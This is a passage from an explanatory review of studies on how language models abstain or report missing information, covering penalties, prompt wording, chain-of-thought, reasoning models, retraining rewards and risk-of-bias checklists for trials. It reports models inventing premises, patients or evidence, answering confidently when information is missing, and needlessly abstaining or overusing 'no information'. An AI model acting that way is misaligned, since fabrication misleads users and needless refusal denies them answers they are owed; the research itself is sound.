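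In the riskiest of the main settings, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight. Answering then has a higher expected score than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 89%. The table gives average scores in this setting, scaled so that answering everything correctly earns 1 and refusing everything earns 0. The prompts in the last two rows split the task into three steps: answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and calculating whether answering was worthwhile.

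| | Medical exams | General knowledge | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores or option to refuse | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scores stated, refusal allowed | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer helped slightly, but they would still have scored far higher by refusing every question. When a right answer earned four or eight points and a wrong one lost one, stating the penalty lowered average scores by up to 0.01. The models refused some questions in these settings even though a random guess would have gained points on average.

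Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6–42% of the science questions. When they were offered a gamble with the same stakes and no question to answer, they refused 93–99% of the time, so they could do the necessary arithmetic when it was the whole task.

The step-by-step version that put all the steps in one prompt seldom did better than simply stating the scores. The version that gave each step its own prompt, and passed the result to the next, helped much more, and the models calculated the expected score far more often. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did best with separate prompts. A list of guiding questions could likewise have little effect if the model goes through it and answers as it would have anyway.

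All of these models are now old, and the questions tested what they knew, not what a document said. Somewhat newer models have also been insensitive to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points for models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models' abstention rates hardly changed. Telling the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding answers whenever the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of ten points or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the stakes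 rose, but still too little.

### Permission may explain the effect credited to questions

Offering abstention as an explicit reply can affect how often models abstain much more than the confidence threshold they are given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The prompts told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

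Many of these abstentions were needless, since every question had an answer and the models got 35% to 61% right when Moon told them never to abstain. The added line also ruled out hedged replies and written reasoning, so permission to abstain may not fully explain the result. But the result shows how much a reply format can change the abstention rate without making the model weigh its chance of being right.

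The guided prompt for the insomnia abstract also allows "not stated" as an answer to every question, so for a fair comparison the direct request must allow it too.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, came close to making this comparison. Three small models received questions with five passages each. Every prompt told the models to use only the passages and to label their decision "answer" or "abstain". When the passages lacked the answer, models given no further guidance answered fewer than 4% of questions, except for one model that answered 26.7% on one of the two datasets. Adding an explicit rule to abstain when the passages were insufficient brought every rate to 1% or below.

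A third prompt kept the option to abstain but first had the model reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient, which is close to a single guiding question. It eliminated the few remaining unsupported answers, but when some of the passages were irrelevant, the models abstained on 11.5% of the questions they had shown they could answer, compared with 8.7% under the explicit rule.

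Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with six models that could search for information. Half of the 1,188 questions had no definite answer, because they asked about something unknown, rested on a false assumption or left out necessary context. One prompt warned that the question might be unanswerable and told the model to reply "I don't know" if so. Another approach added a separate first step, in which the model used a list of reasons why a question might be unanswerable to decide whether this one was.

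| | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Plain instruction | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Separate check first | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 63.4% | 69.6% |

The separate check added only 1.3 points to what the plain instruction achieved, and its effect varied widely between models. It raised GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate by about 10 points over the plain instruction but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by 4 points. It lowered Qwen3-235B's abstention rate by 7 points. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that a standing instruction describing when to abstain increased abstention without any guiding questions.

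Permission and a clear rule therefore probably explain much of a guided prompt's improvement over a direct request. Neither Setiawan nor Xie and colleagues tested a list of specific questions about a document, such as one about dropouts and another about randomisation, so such a list might still improve reporting further.

### Where an instruction falls short

When a source simply lacks a requested detail, a model given a clear instruction rarely invents an answer, so guiding questions can do little to reduce invention further. They could still keep the model from declining to answer when the source has the answer, or from leaving a gap unmentioned. Questions have more room to help when the gap is harder to notice, or when keeping to the source doesn't solve the problem.

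Misleading sources are one such case, but asking a model about what the source contains is unlikely to help. Setiawan replaced the correct answers in passages with wrong ones, for example by changing a singer's name. Under the explicit rule, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions about these passages, and reasoning about whether the information was sufficient lowered this only to 37.8%. The passages still appeared to contain an answer, so a model asked whether the information was there could correctly say yes. Detecting the error would require another source or the model's own knowledge.

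Guiding questions are more promising for incomplete requests. With search available and no special instruction, the nine models in Xie and colleagues' main test abstained on only 22% of questions that lacked necessary context, compared with about 60% for each of the other two kinds of unanswerable question. An instruction to keep to the source doesn't establish which war a user means by "the war". The model has to detect that there are several possibilities, and a question about what the user has left unspecified could prompt it to check for them.

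The wording of an instruction can also direct the model to a particular problem. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice maths questions and allowed models to abstain. They compared three instructions: one stated only the penalty for a wrong choice, one was about abstaining when unsure, and one was about abstaining when no option was valid. The table shows how often three of the models still chose a wrong option, counting only questions they had consistently answered correctly when the correct option was present.

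| | Penalty only | If unsure | If no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |

Naming the exact problem worked better than a general warning about uncertainty for all six models in this comparison. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Even with the best instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of such questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. On a smaller set covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini did so on 42.2%.

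Asking "does the abstract give a result for the usual-care group?" names a possible gap in the same way, which is a good reason to think specific questions could outperform a general instruction. But none of Kim and Jung's five measures counts how often models abstained needlessly, so the more specific instruction may also have made them reject lists that did contain the right answer.

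## Whether step-by-step reasoning alone helps

A guiding-question prompt makes the model write before it answers, which might help regardless of what the questions are. Chain-of-thought prompting isolates this effect because it has the model write out its reasoning without specifying what to consider. If "think step by step" led models to report a missing dropout count as often as a list of questions did, the list would be unnecessary.

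### How reasoning can expose a gap or hide it

Writing out the steps can expose a missing premise because the calculation eventually requires a number that isn't there. Suppose someone asks a model what share of the insomnia trial's 120 participants dropped out. If the model writes out the division, it needs the number of dropouts and may detect that the abstract doesn't give it, whereas a model that answers immediately can produce "9%" without attempting the division.

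Step-by-step reasoning can also hide missing information. A model predicts each word from everything before it, including its own reasoning, so later steps can use a figure it tentatively suggested earlier as a premise, just as they can use a figure from the source.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, print a reply in which both things happen. They took a school maths problem and removed one piece of information. What remained said that Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and asked for the original price. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, replied that it needed the discount and asked for it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote dozens of paragraphs, which went roughly like this:

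1. "Last year's" suggests that the shop had reduced the price.
2. The problem gives no discount, and without one the original price is impossible to work out.
3. Perhaps the standard discount is 25%, though the problem doesn't say so.
4. After some thoughts about sales tax and other readings, the most plausible answer is $26, assuming a discount of 25%.
5. If P is the original price, 0.75 × P = 19.50, so P = 26.

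By the second step, the model had identified that the discount was missing. In the third step, it filled in 25% and labelled the figure as a guess. In the final reply, it called 25% "a common assumption" and used it to calculate an answer, with correct arithmetic. The original problem did specify a 25% discount, so the model may have recalled the number from its training text, but the version it was given did not include it.

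A model can also get its assumption from the answer options. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, the reasoning model s1.1 answered a multiple-choice question about how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall, with the ladder's length removed. It wrote that the length was missing, tried lengths of 5, 6 and 3√2 metres, and worked backwards from the options. It then chose 6√2 metres per second, which it had just described as a very high speed.

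### Early results with chain-of-thought prompts

By 2024, the evidence on prompting was mixed. In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked five models whether queries such as "When did he land on the moon?" were ambiguous. The models either judged each query directly or first wrote an analysis of its possible ambiguity. Roughly half the queries were ambiguous, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers also measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They estimated confidence from how closely four sampled answers agreed.

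| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, analysis first | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, analysis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.3% | 57.4% | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.4% | 53.1% | 48.2 | 47.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 21.5 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 55.5% | 51.0% | 28.5 | 45.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Instruct | 45.7% | 45.6% | 22.4 | 19.9 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting may make small models overconfident. Their results clearly support this for only one of the four smaller models, Llama 2 13B Chat, which became less accurate while its calibration error rose by more than half. The other three became slightly better calibrated, and ChatGPT became both more accurate and better calibrated.

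But the gains were small. No model reached 58%, even though the prompt told it what to analyse, which makes the prompt closer to a guiding question than to free reasoning. Writing an analysis first raised the share of ChatGPT's clarifying questions to users that people found helpful from 46% to 50%, but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 37% to 33%. All five models are long out of date, so these results are mainly useful as a warning that the same prompt can help one model and harm another.

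### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

With reasoning models, the steps come from training rather than from the prompt. AbstentionBench, from 2025, compared two such models with the ordinary models from which their developers had made them. Its datasets cover six reasons to abstain:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
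- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the accompanying text lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Only the last two are gaps in a source or a request. The table gives averages over the whole benchmark.

| | Abstained when it should have | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 46% | 81% |
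| Qwen2.5 32B (ordinary) | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 43% | 80% |

Reasoning training made both models more accurate, but their abstention rate fell by an average of 24 points. It fell even in maths and science, where such training helps most. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66%, the same as Llama 3.3, though there is no public version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with.

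The method may have exaggerated the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and, for s1.1, began the reply with the words "Final Answer:", which do little to encourage the model to report that information is missing.

Fan and colleagues found a similar difference without that cue. They define a missing premise precisely. Let P be the premises of a problem, Q its question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow logically. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if:

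|F(P, Q)| = 1 but |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1

The full problem has exactly one answer, in other words, and the shortened one has none or several. The researchers built four sets of incomplete problems:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b)
- 300 elementary problems whose final question came from a different problem
- 582 school problems from the benchmark GSM8K, each missing one of its two or three numerical conditions
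- 58 competition problems, each missing one necessary premise

They checked the last three sets by hand to exclude problems that someone could still solve. The open models received no standing instructions, so nothing told them that they could abstain. These are the results for the GSM8K problems, with the original versions for comparison:

| | Type | Abstained, incomplete | Abstained, complete | Tokens, incomplete | Tokens, complete |
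|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | ordinary | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ordinary | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | reasoning | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1 32B | reasoning | 16.0% | 0.2% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

When a premise was missing, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as usual, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less. All the reasoning models except o1 abstained far less than the ordinary models. The ordinary models also worked in steps, since GPT-4o's replies to incomplete problems averaged nearly five paragraphs of working. The comparison is therefore between short reasoning and very long reasoning.

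Response bias (c) rose from about 1.4 for Qwen2.5 to 1.9 for s1.1, so s1.1 was more inclined to answer. Discrimination (d') fell from about 2.4 to 1.9, but this drop is less certain because the estimate depends on only three needless abstentions by one model and one by the other, out of 582 problems.

The ranking was different on the competition problems, where o1 abstained on 30.8% and o1-mini on 25.0%, compared with 15.4% for each of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and s1.1, and 3.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 2 27B, an ordinary model, had the highest rate at 38.5% but also abstained on 11.5% of the complete versions. Detecting the gap in such a problem takes some mathematics, so reasoning can help more, although 58 problems are too few to be sure.

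### Whether the steps or the training cause the loss

These comparisons involve models with different training, so they don't establish that writing steps makes a model abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by limiting a single model, s1.1, to between 512 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose, but it abstained less often on one set of incomplete maths problems and no more often on another. The pattern didn't hold for o1. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, it abstained on 63%, 78% and 60% of incomplete science questions, and its rates on two maths sets barely changed.

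A model can pick up the habit by imitating another model's reasoning. Fan and colleagues trained the ordinary model Qwen2.5 7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables. It then wrote longer replies to school maths problems and abstained less when the problems were incomplete. Rewarding correct answers seems to reduce abstention less by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, lowered average abstention only from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger.

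Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment here, which changed what the training rewarded. They first examined where reasoning models mention that information is missing. A judge model checked the reasoning sentence by sentence and found the first mention within about the first quarter, so the models kept reasoning long after they had stated a reason to stop. People, by contrast, spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

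The researchers then retrained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using this reward:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. If no sentence does, the penalty is zero. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then rightly abstains. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it stopped at sentence 12 instead, its reward would be about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but in practice the reasoning got shorter and the first mention stayed where it was or moved earlier.

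Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. The token counts in the table are averages across all four models. The percentages cover the three smaller models on AbstentionBench questions, excluding those about opinions and false premises.

| Reward | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable questions | Abstained when it should have | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
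| None (original models) | 1,261 | 69% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness, with a penalty for length | 243 | 84% | 64% |
| Correctness, with a penalty for reasoning after the gap | 591 | 77% | 72% |

The new reward preserved accuracy on answerable questions in this comparison and shortened reasoning by 44% across both kinds of question. Over the full test, it raised abstention by 17.5 percentage points (the figure in the paper's results section; the abstract gives 14.7%) and lowered answering accuracy by 3 points.

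The row for correctness alone is better evidence about step-by-step reasoning, because those models reasoned at almost their original length and still abstained much more. Long reasoning therefore does not by itself prevent abstention. The original models had lacked a reward for abstaining when that was right. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmark scores, and it suggests that the poor results of 2025 were due more to how developers trained those models than to writing out steps. However, the retrained models were small, and the training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions.

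### When reasoning helps

A few results favour step-by-step reasoning. ChatGPT improved in the CLAMBER test, o1 did best on incomplete school problems, and Min and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting helped on CROWN-QA. Setiawan's reasoning prompt removed the last few unsupported answers but led to more needless abstentions.

The results differ partly because the tasks did. In CLAMBER and in Setiawan's prompt, models reasoned about whether something was unclear or missing. Fan and colleagues asked only for a number, so the models used their reasoning to find one. Reasoning seems more likely to expose a gap when the prompt directs the model to look for one, as a guiding question does. The model also matters, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had different results on the same problems.

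Including an abstention rule in the prompt also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues' standing instruction about when to abstain worked on both ordinary and reasoning models, without markedly increasing needless abstentions. Reasoning models often note that information is missing but answer anyway, as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found, so a rule may help by specifying what to do once they have noted it.

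Telling models to abstain doesn't remove the difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones, though. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned every model that information might be missing and told it to stop reasoning at once and abstain if so. Before retraining, the reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering. Their ordinary counterparts showed the opposite pattern, mainly because of four of the six model families tested.

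Published prompts often combine step-by-step reasoning with permission to abstain, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses one prompt with instructions to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. A version for another model omits the permission but keeps an instruction to think carefully. Comparing such prompts measures the effect of the permission, not of the reasoning.

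The available figures for recent leading models show that they often fail to report missing information, but not why. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (May 2026) tested closed and open models that it calls frontier models. They solved most complete questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. The study also trained two open reasoning models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and both then noticed and reported missing information more often, in line with Tsvilodub and colleagues' result. It did not compare the frontier models with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning steps helped or hindered them.

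### Why reasoned mistakes are harder to detect

Reasoning can also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, first gave small open models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. A low probability is a useful warning sign if wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the probability doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

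On a set of science questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered this score from 86% to 77%, because the model had become confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, accuracy rose from 67% to 88% and the score fell from 78% to 70%. Some of the decline may come from the questions themselves, because the ones a model still gets wrong after reasoning are probably more deceptive.

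The likely cause is the same as in the problem about Kyle's book. Once the model's reasoning includes a guessed discount of 25%, the answer of $26 follows almost automatically, so a high probability for "26" reflects the arithmetic rather than the guess.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight methods of detecting false answers, in 768 combinations of method, prompt, model, dataset and marking scheme. Detection got worse in 440 of them, or 57%, and it worsened most for methods that ask the model to assess its own answer. In one case, the researchers asked for Walter Matthau's first film using least-to-most prompting, which has a model break a question into simpler ones. The model gave the wrong film, citing "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Least-to-most prompting resembles a series of guiding questions, so a guided prompt could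 also make false answers harder to detect.

Methods that sample several answers and compare them did better. In the Matthau example, one such method found the correct film in three of 15 samples, which at least showed that the model was unsure. The experiments concerned false facts rather than missing information, but the same check could work for a dropout count. If repeated runs gave eleven, nine and fourteen dropouts, the disagreement would show that the model was guessing. The check would be less useful for a conventional assumption, such as a 25% discount, because every run might make the same one.

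## Putting a fixed list of questions to a document

Reasoning tends to help a model notice missing information when the prompt tells it where to look. The simplest way to do that is to write a list of questions in advance and use the same list for every document. This suits work such as a medical review, where someone needs the same facts from dozens of trials.

For the insomnia abstract, the prompt might read:

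> For each question, copy the words of the abstract that answer it. If there are none, write "not stated".
>
> 1. Does the abstract state how many people the researchers randomised?
> 2. Does the abstract state how they generated the random sequence?
> 3. Does the abstract state how many people in the app group dropped out?
> 4. Does the abstract state how many people in the usual-care group dropped out?
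> 5. Does the abstract give a sleep result for the app group?
> 6. Does the abstract give a sleep result for the usual-care group?
> 7. Does the abstract compare the two groups' results?

A correct reply quotes the abstract for questions 1 and 5 and gives "not stated" for the other five. Each question is about a single fact and doesn't suggest whether the abstract contains it. The model answers with a quotation or "not stated" instead of yes or no, so a tendency to answer "no" can't be mistaken for careful reading.

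### Questions that take the answer for granted

A less careful list might include the question "Which randomisation method was used?" That question only makes sense if the text names a method, and it calls for an answer such as "a computer-generated sequence". The question "Does the text state a randomisation method?" has a correct answer whether or not the text names one.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much such wording affects models. They queried six models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, wording the query for each claim in five ways. One was a neutral question, and the others expressed increasing confidence in the claim, ending with a demand for an evidence-based article supporting it.

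With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% when the wording was most insistent. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11 points. Insistent wording made the models agree more often with both true and false claims, which looks like a change in response bias.

These claims were false, whereas the question about the randomisation method only assumes that the text includes a detail it leaves out. The figures therefore don't apply directly to documents with gaps. But a neutral question is no harder to write than a loaded one, so there is little reason to risk using the loaded one.

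Another approach is to leave the question as it is and have a model check its presuppositions first. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tests a procedure in which the model lists a question's presuppositions and marks each one "true" or "false", with no option such as "cannot tell". According to the paper's subtitle, weak verification makes answers to general questions worse. Someone writing a fixed list can avoid this problem by removing the presuppositions once, by hand.

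### One fact per question

Models also miss gaps when a question covers several facts and the text gives only some of them. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) found this in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, where five models applied a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder. The checklist assesses how fully a paper reports a statistical method that sorts people into classes by how they change over time. The models gave a short rationale and a supporting quotation before each answer.

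One question was whether a paper reported the number of cases in each class "for all models tested" (meaning statistical models). The language models often found the numbers for one statistical model and answered yes, while the human experts answered no because the numbers for the others were missing. Another question was whether the paper included information about the distribution of the variables. The language models accepted minimal descriptive statistics, but the experts wanted evidence that the researchers had tested or stated their assumptions.

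The researchers then revised the checklist by splitting the question about class sizes into one about the final model and one about all the models, adding concrete examples to vague questions, and removing "if so" follow-ups. Agreement among the five language models and the human expert, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same papers. The language models' average accuracy on each list's worst questions was about 10–20% for the old list and about 40–60% for the new one.

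Some of that improvement probably came from dropping the four troublesome questions. Van der Kuil and colleagues also had to convert the experts' old answers to fit the new questions. But the kind of error they describe could also occur with the insomnia abstract. A model asked "Does the abstract report the results?" could answer yes even if the abstract gave results only for the app group, which is why the list above has separate questions for each group and for the comparison.

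### Quotations and the "no information" option

When a question asks whether a text reports something, "no" means the information is missing. A question about the trial itself needs a third answer, such as "not reported". Answering "no" to "Was the allocation sequence random?" means that the researchers did not assign people at random, which is different from the text not describing how they assigned them.

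Requiring a quotation for every positive answer makes the answers much quicker to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is real. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, used GPT-3.5 to extract cancer stages from pathology reports and give evidence for each finding. When a report was blank and the model received only the instructions, it usually made up a patient. In another 15 cases, the report form was missing, and the model correctly answered "unknown" in only five.

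Newer models may do this less, but insisting on evidence can still encourage models to invent it. Sathyanathan and her co-authors read 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article supporting the claim. A program can catch an invented quotation by searching the document for the exact words.

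Checking that a quotation is real doesn't show whether it answers the question. Asked how the researchers generated the random sequence, a model might quote "We randomised 120 adults" from the insomnia abstract. The list therefore needs a rule for such answers, for instance that the word "randomised" alone does not count as a method.

Giving inferences a separate label can also help. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put a questionnaire to papers about computer simulations and told the model to indicate when information was missing or had to be inferred. The model identified its inferences as such instead of stating them confidently. With such a label, readers could at least tell that a plausible answer about the insomnia trial was a guess.

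### The questions reviewers ask about medical trials

Medical reviewers have long used lists of this kind. A systematic review collects the trials on a question, and the reviewers examine each one for flaws that could distort its result. Many use RoB 2, the second version of a risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews. It has 22 "signalling questions" in five groups, called domains:

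- how the researchers randomised people
- whether anyone departed from the planned treatment
- whether outcome data are missing
- how the researchers measured the outcome
- whether they selected which result to report

Each question has five possible answers: yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. Some questions apply only if earlier ones were answered in a particular way. Flowcharts then convert the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain and for the trial as a whole. A trained reviewer needs half an hour or more per trial.

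The first question is "Was the allocation sequence random?" Under the guidance, reviewers should answer yes if the report mentions a method such as computer-generated numbers or coin tossing, and no if the researchers used something predictable, such as dates of birth. If the report only states that the study was randomised, as the insomnia abstract does, the right answer is "no information".

The same guidance permits the answer "probably yes" when an experienced unit ran a large trial and published it in a journal with a strict word limit. This is reasonable for judging bias, because such a unit very likely did randomise properly. But the answer fills a gap in the document with an assumption, so a list meant to find missing information should omit the "probably" answers or record them separately.

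### How four models used "no information"

Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) built *ROBOTO2*, a tool that puts the RoB 2 questions to a language model and lets a reviewer correct the answers. They also released assessments of 521 trials in children, with 8,954 answered questions and 1,202 supporting passages. Experts completed 245 of the assessments by hand and 276 with help from the tool. The researchers tested models only on the 245 done by hand, to keep the model's suggestions from influencing the reference answers.

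They merged "yes" with "probably yes" and "no" with "probably no", which left three possible answers. The models received either the whole paper or the paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the question. The table gives overall F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| | One paragraph | Five paragraphs | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
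| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.53 | not tested |

Claude's scores for the separate domains were higher than its overall score, ranging from 0.77 to 0.88 with the full paper. An average over the same answers could not be lower than every domain score, so the paper must have calculated the overall score differently.

Similar scores concealed large differences in how the models used "no information". Chintalapati and colleagues published counts of each kind of error, averaged over the different ways of supplying the paper. Treating the experts' "no information" answers as the true gaps, those counts give these rates:

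| | Unsupported answers | Needless "no information" | Discrimination (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 41% | 0.69 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 27% | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 26% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 2% | 0.06 | 2.09 |

GPT-3.5 almost never chose "no information", even though the prompt offered it every time and explained when to use it. GPT-4o overused it most, choosing it for 41% of the questions that the experts could answer. Claude chose it less readily than GPT-4o but was about as good at telling the questions the experts could answer from those they couldn't.

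All four values of d' are low, but the test probably understates the models' ability. The paragraph that the search program ranked as most relevant contained the experts' evidence only 27% of the time, and the top five included it only 52% of the time. A model that answered "no information" about an irrelevant paragraph was right about the text it was given. The experts were also inconsistent, with a kappa of only 0.40 when two of them assessed the same 20 papers.

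Cochrane's guidance does not explain every possible answer to every question, and the researchers found that models may favour the answers it does explain. They therefore added explanations for the rest, which anyone writing a list of questions could also do. Giving the models worked examples made little difference.

Reviewers who used the tool with GPT-3.5 replaced 42% of its answers. Without their corrections, the tool would have rated 101 of the 276 trials as high risk, compared with 47 with them.

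### Which questions go wrong

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined the errors question by question in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*. They gave 40 trials to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared its answers with the ones three reviewers had agreed on. Excluding two questions that almost never applied, the model's answers matched the reviewers' 83.2% of the time on average.

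The model sometimes found the right passage but still answered wrongly. In one case it extracted a sentence explaining that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's RAND function, and then answered "no information". Requiring a quotation lets a reader spot such a mistake, because the quoted evidence contradicts the answer.

Other errors carried over from one question to the next. The model sometimes misread how many people the researchers had randomised or how many had finished the trial, so it miscalculated the proportion with missing data and got later questions about that data wrong. When it wrongly decided that nobody had departed from the planned treatment, it skipped the follow-up questions. Long chains of conditional questions are therefore risky, and a list for the insomnia abstract should ask directly about dropouts in each group, rather than only asking about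 dropouts "if any".

Early versions of the prompt included a "not applicable" option, which Claude overused, so the researchers removed it. They also found that asking one question per response improved accuracy, though they gave no figure. They did not adopt this method because it was slow and ran into limits on access to the model.

Claude sometimes ignored the RoB 2 flowcharts when it rated a whole domain. When the researchers used a program to apply the flowcharts to Claude's answers, agreement with the reviewers rose from 55% to 95% for one version of the domain on departures from treatment. A model may therefore answer the questions on a list reasonably well and still draw the wrong conclusion from its answers.

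#### When the reviewers fill the gap

Reviewers also disagree about what to do when a report leaves out information. In explaining why their own reviewers differed from Cochrane authors, Huang and colleagues note that Cochrane authors sometimes assumed sound randomisation because an experienced team had run the trial. Their own reviewers kept to the published text. On randomisation, Claude agreed with Huang's reviewers in 85% of cases and with the Cochrane authors in 75%. On selective reporting, the figures were 94% and 74%.

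This may explain a result that otherwise looks bad for the models. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had the reasoning model o3-mini assess 29 trials twice and compared its ratings with Cochrane's, which they used as the standard. Its accuracy was lowest on randomisation, at 62.1%. But in nine of the 11 trials it got wrong, it rated the risk higher than Cochrane did, as one would expect if it detected that a method was unreported where the Cochrane authors had assumed one. Lai and colleagues also found that in 55 of the 74 disagreements across all five domains, the model and the Cochrane authors had relied on the same information and judged it differently.

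*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the methods sections of 75 trials and asked it to apply the older version of Cochrane's tool, allowing it to answer "insufficient information". GPT-4o agreed with the Cochrane authors on randomisation in 78.7% of trials, but on the overall rating in only 50.7%.

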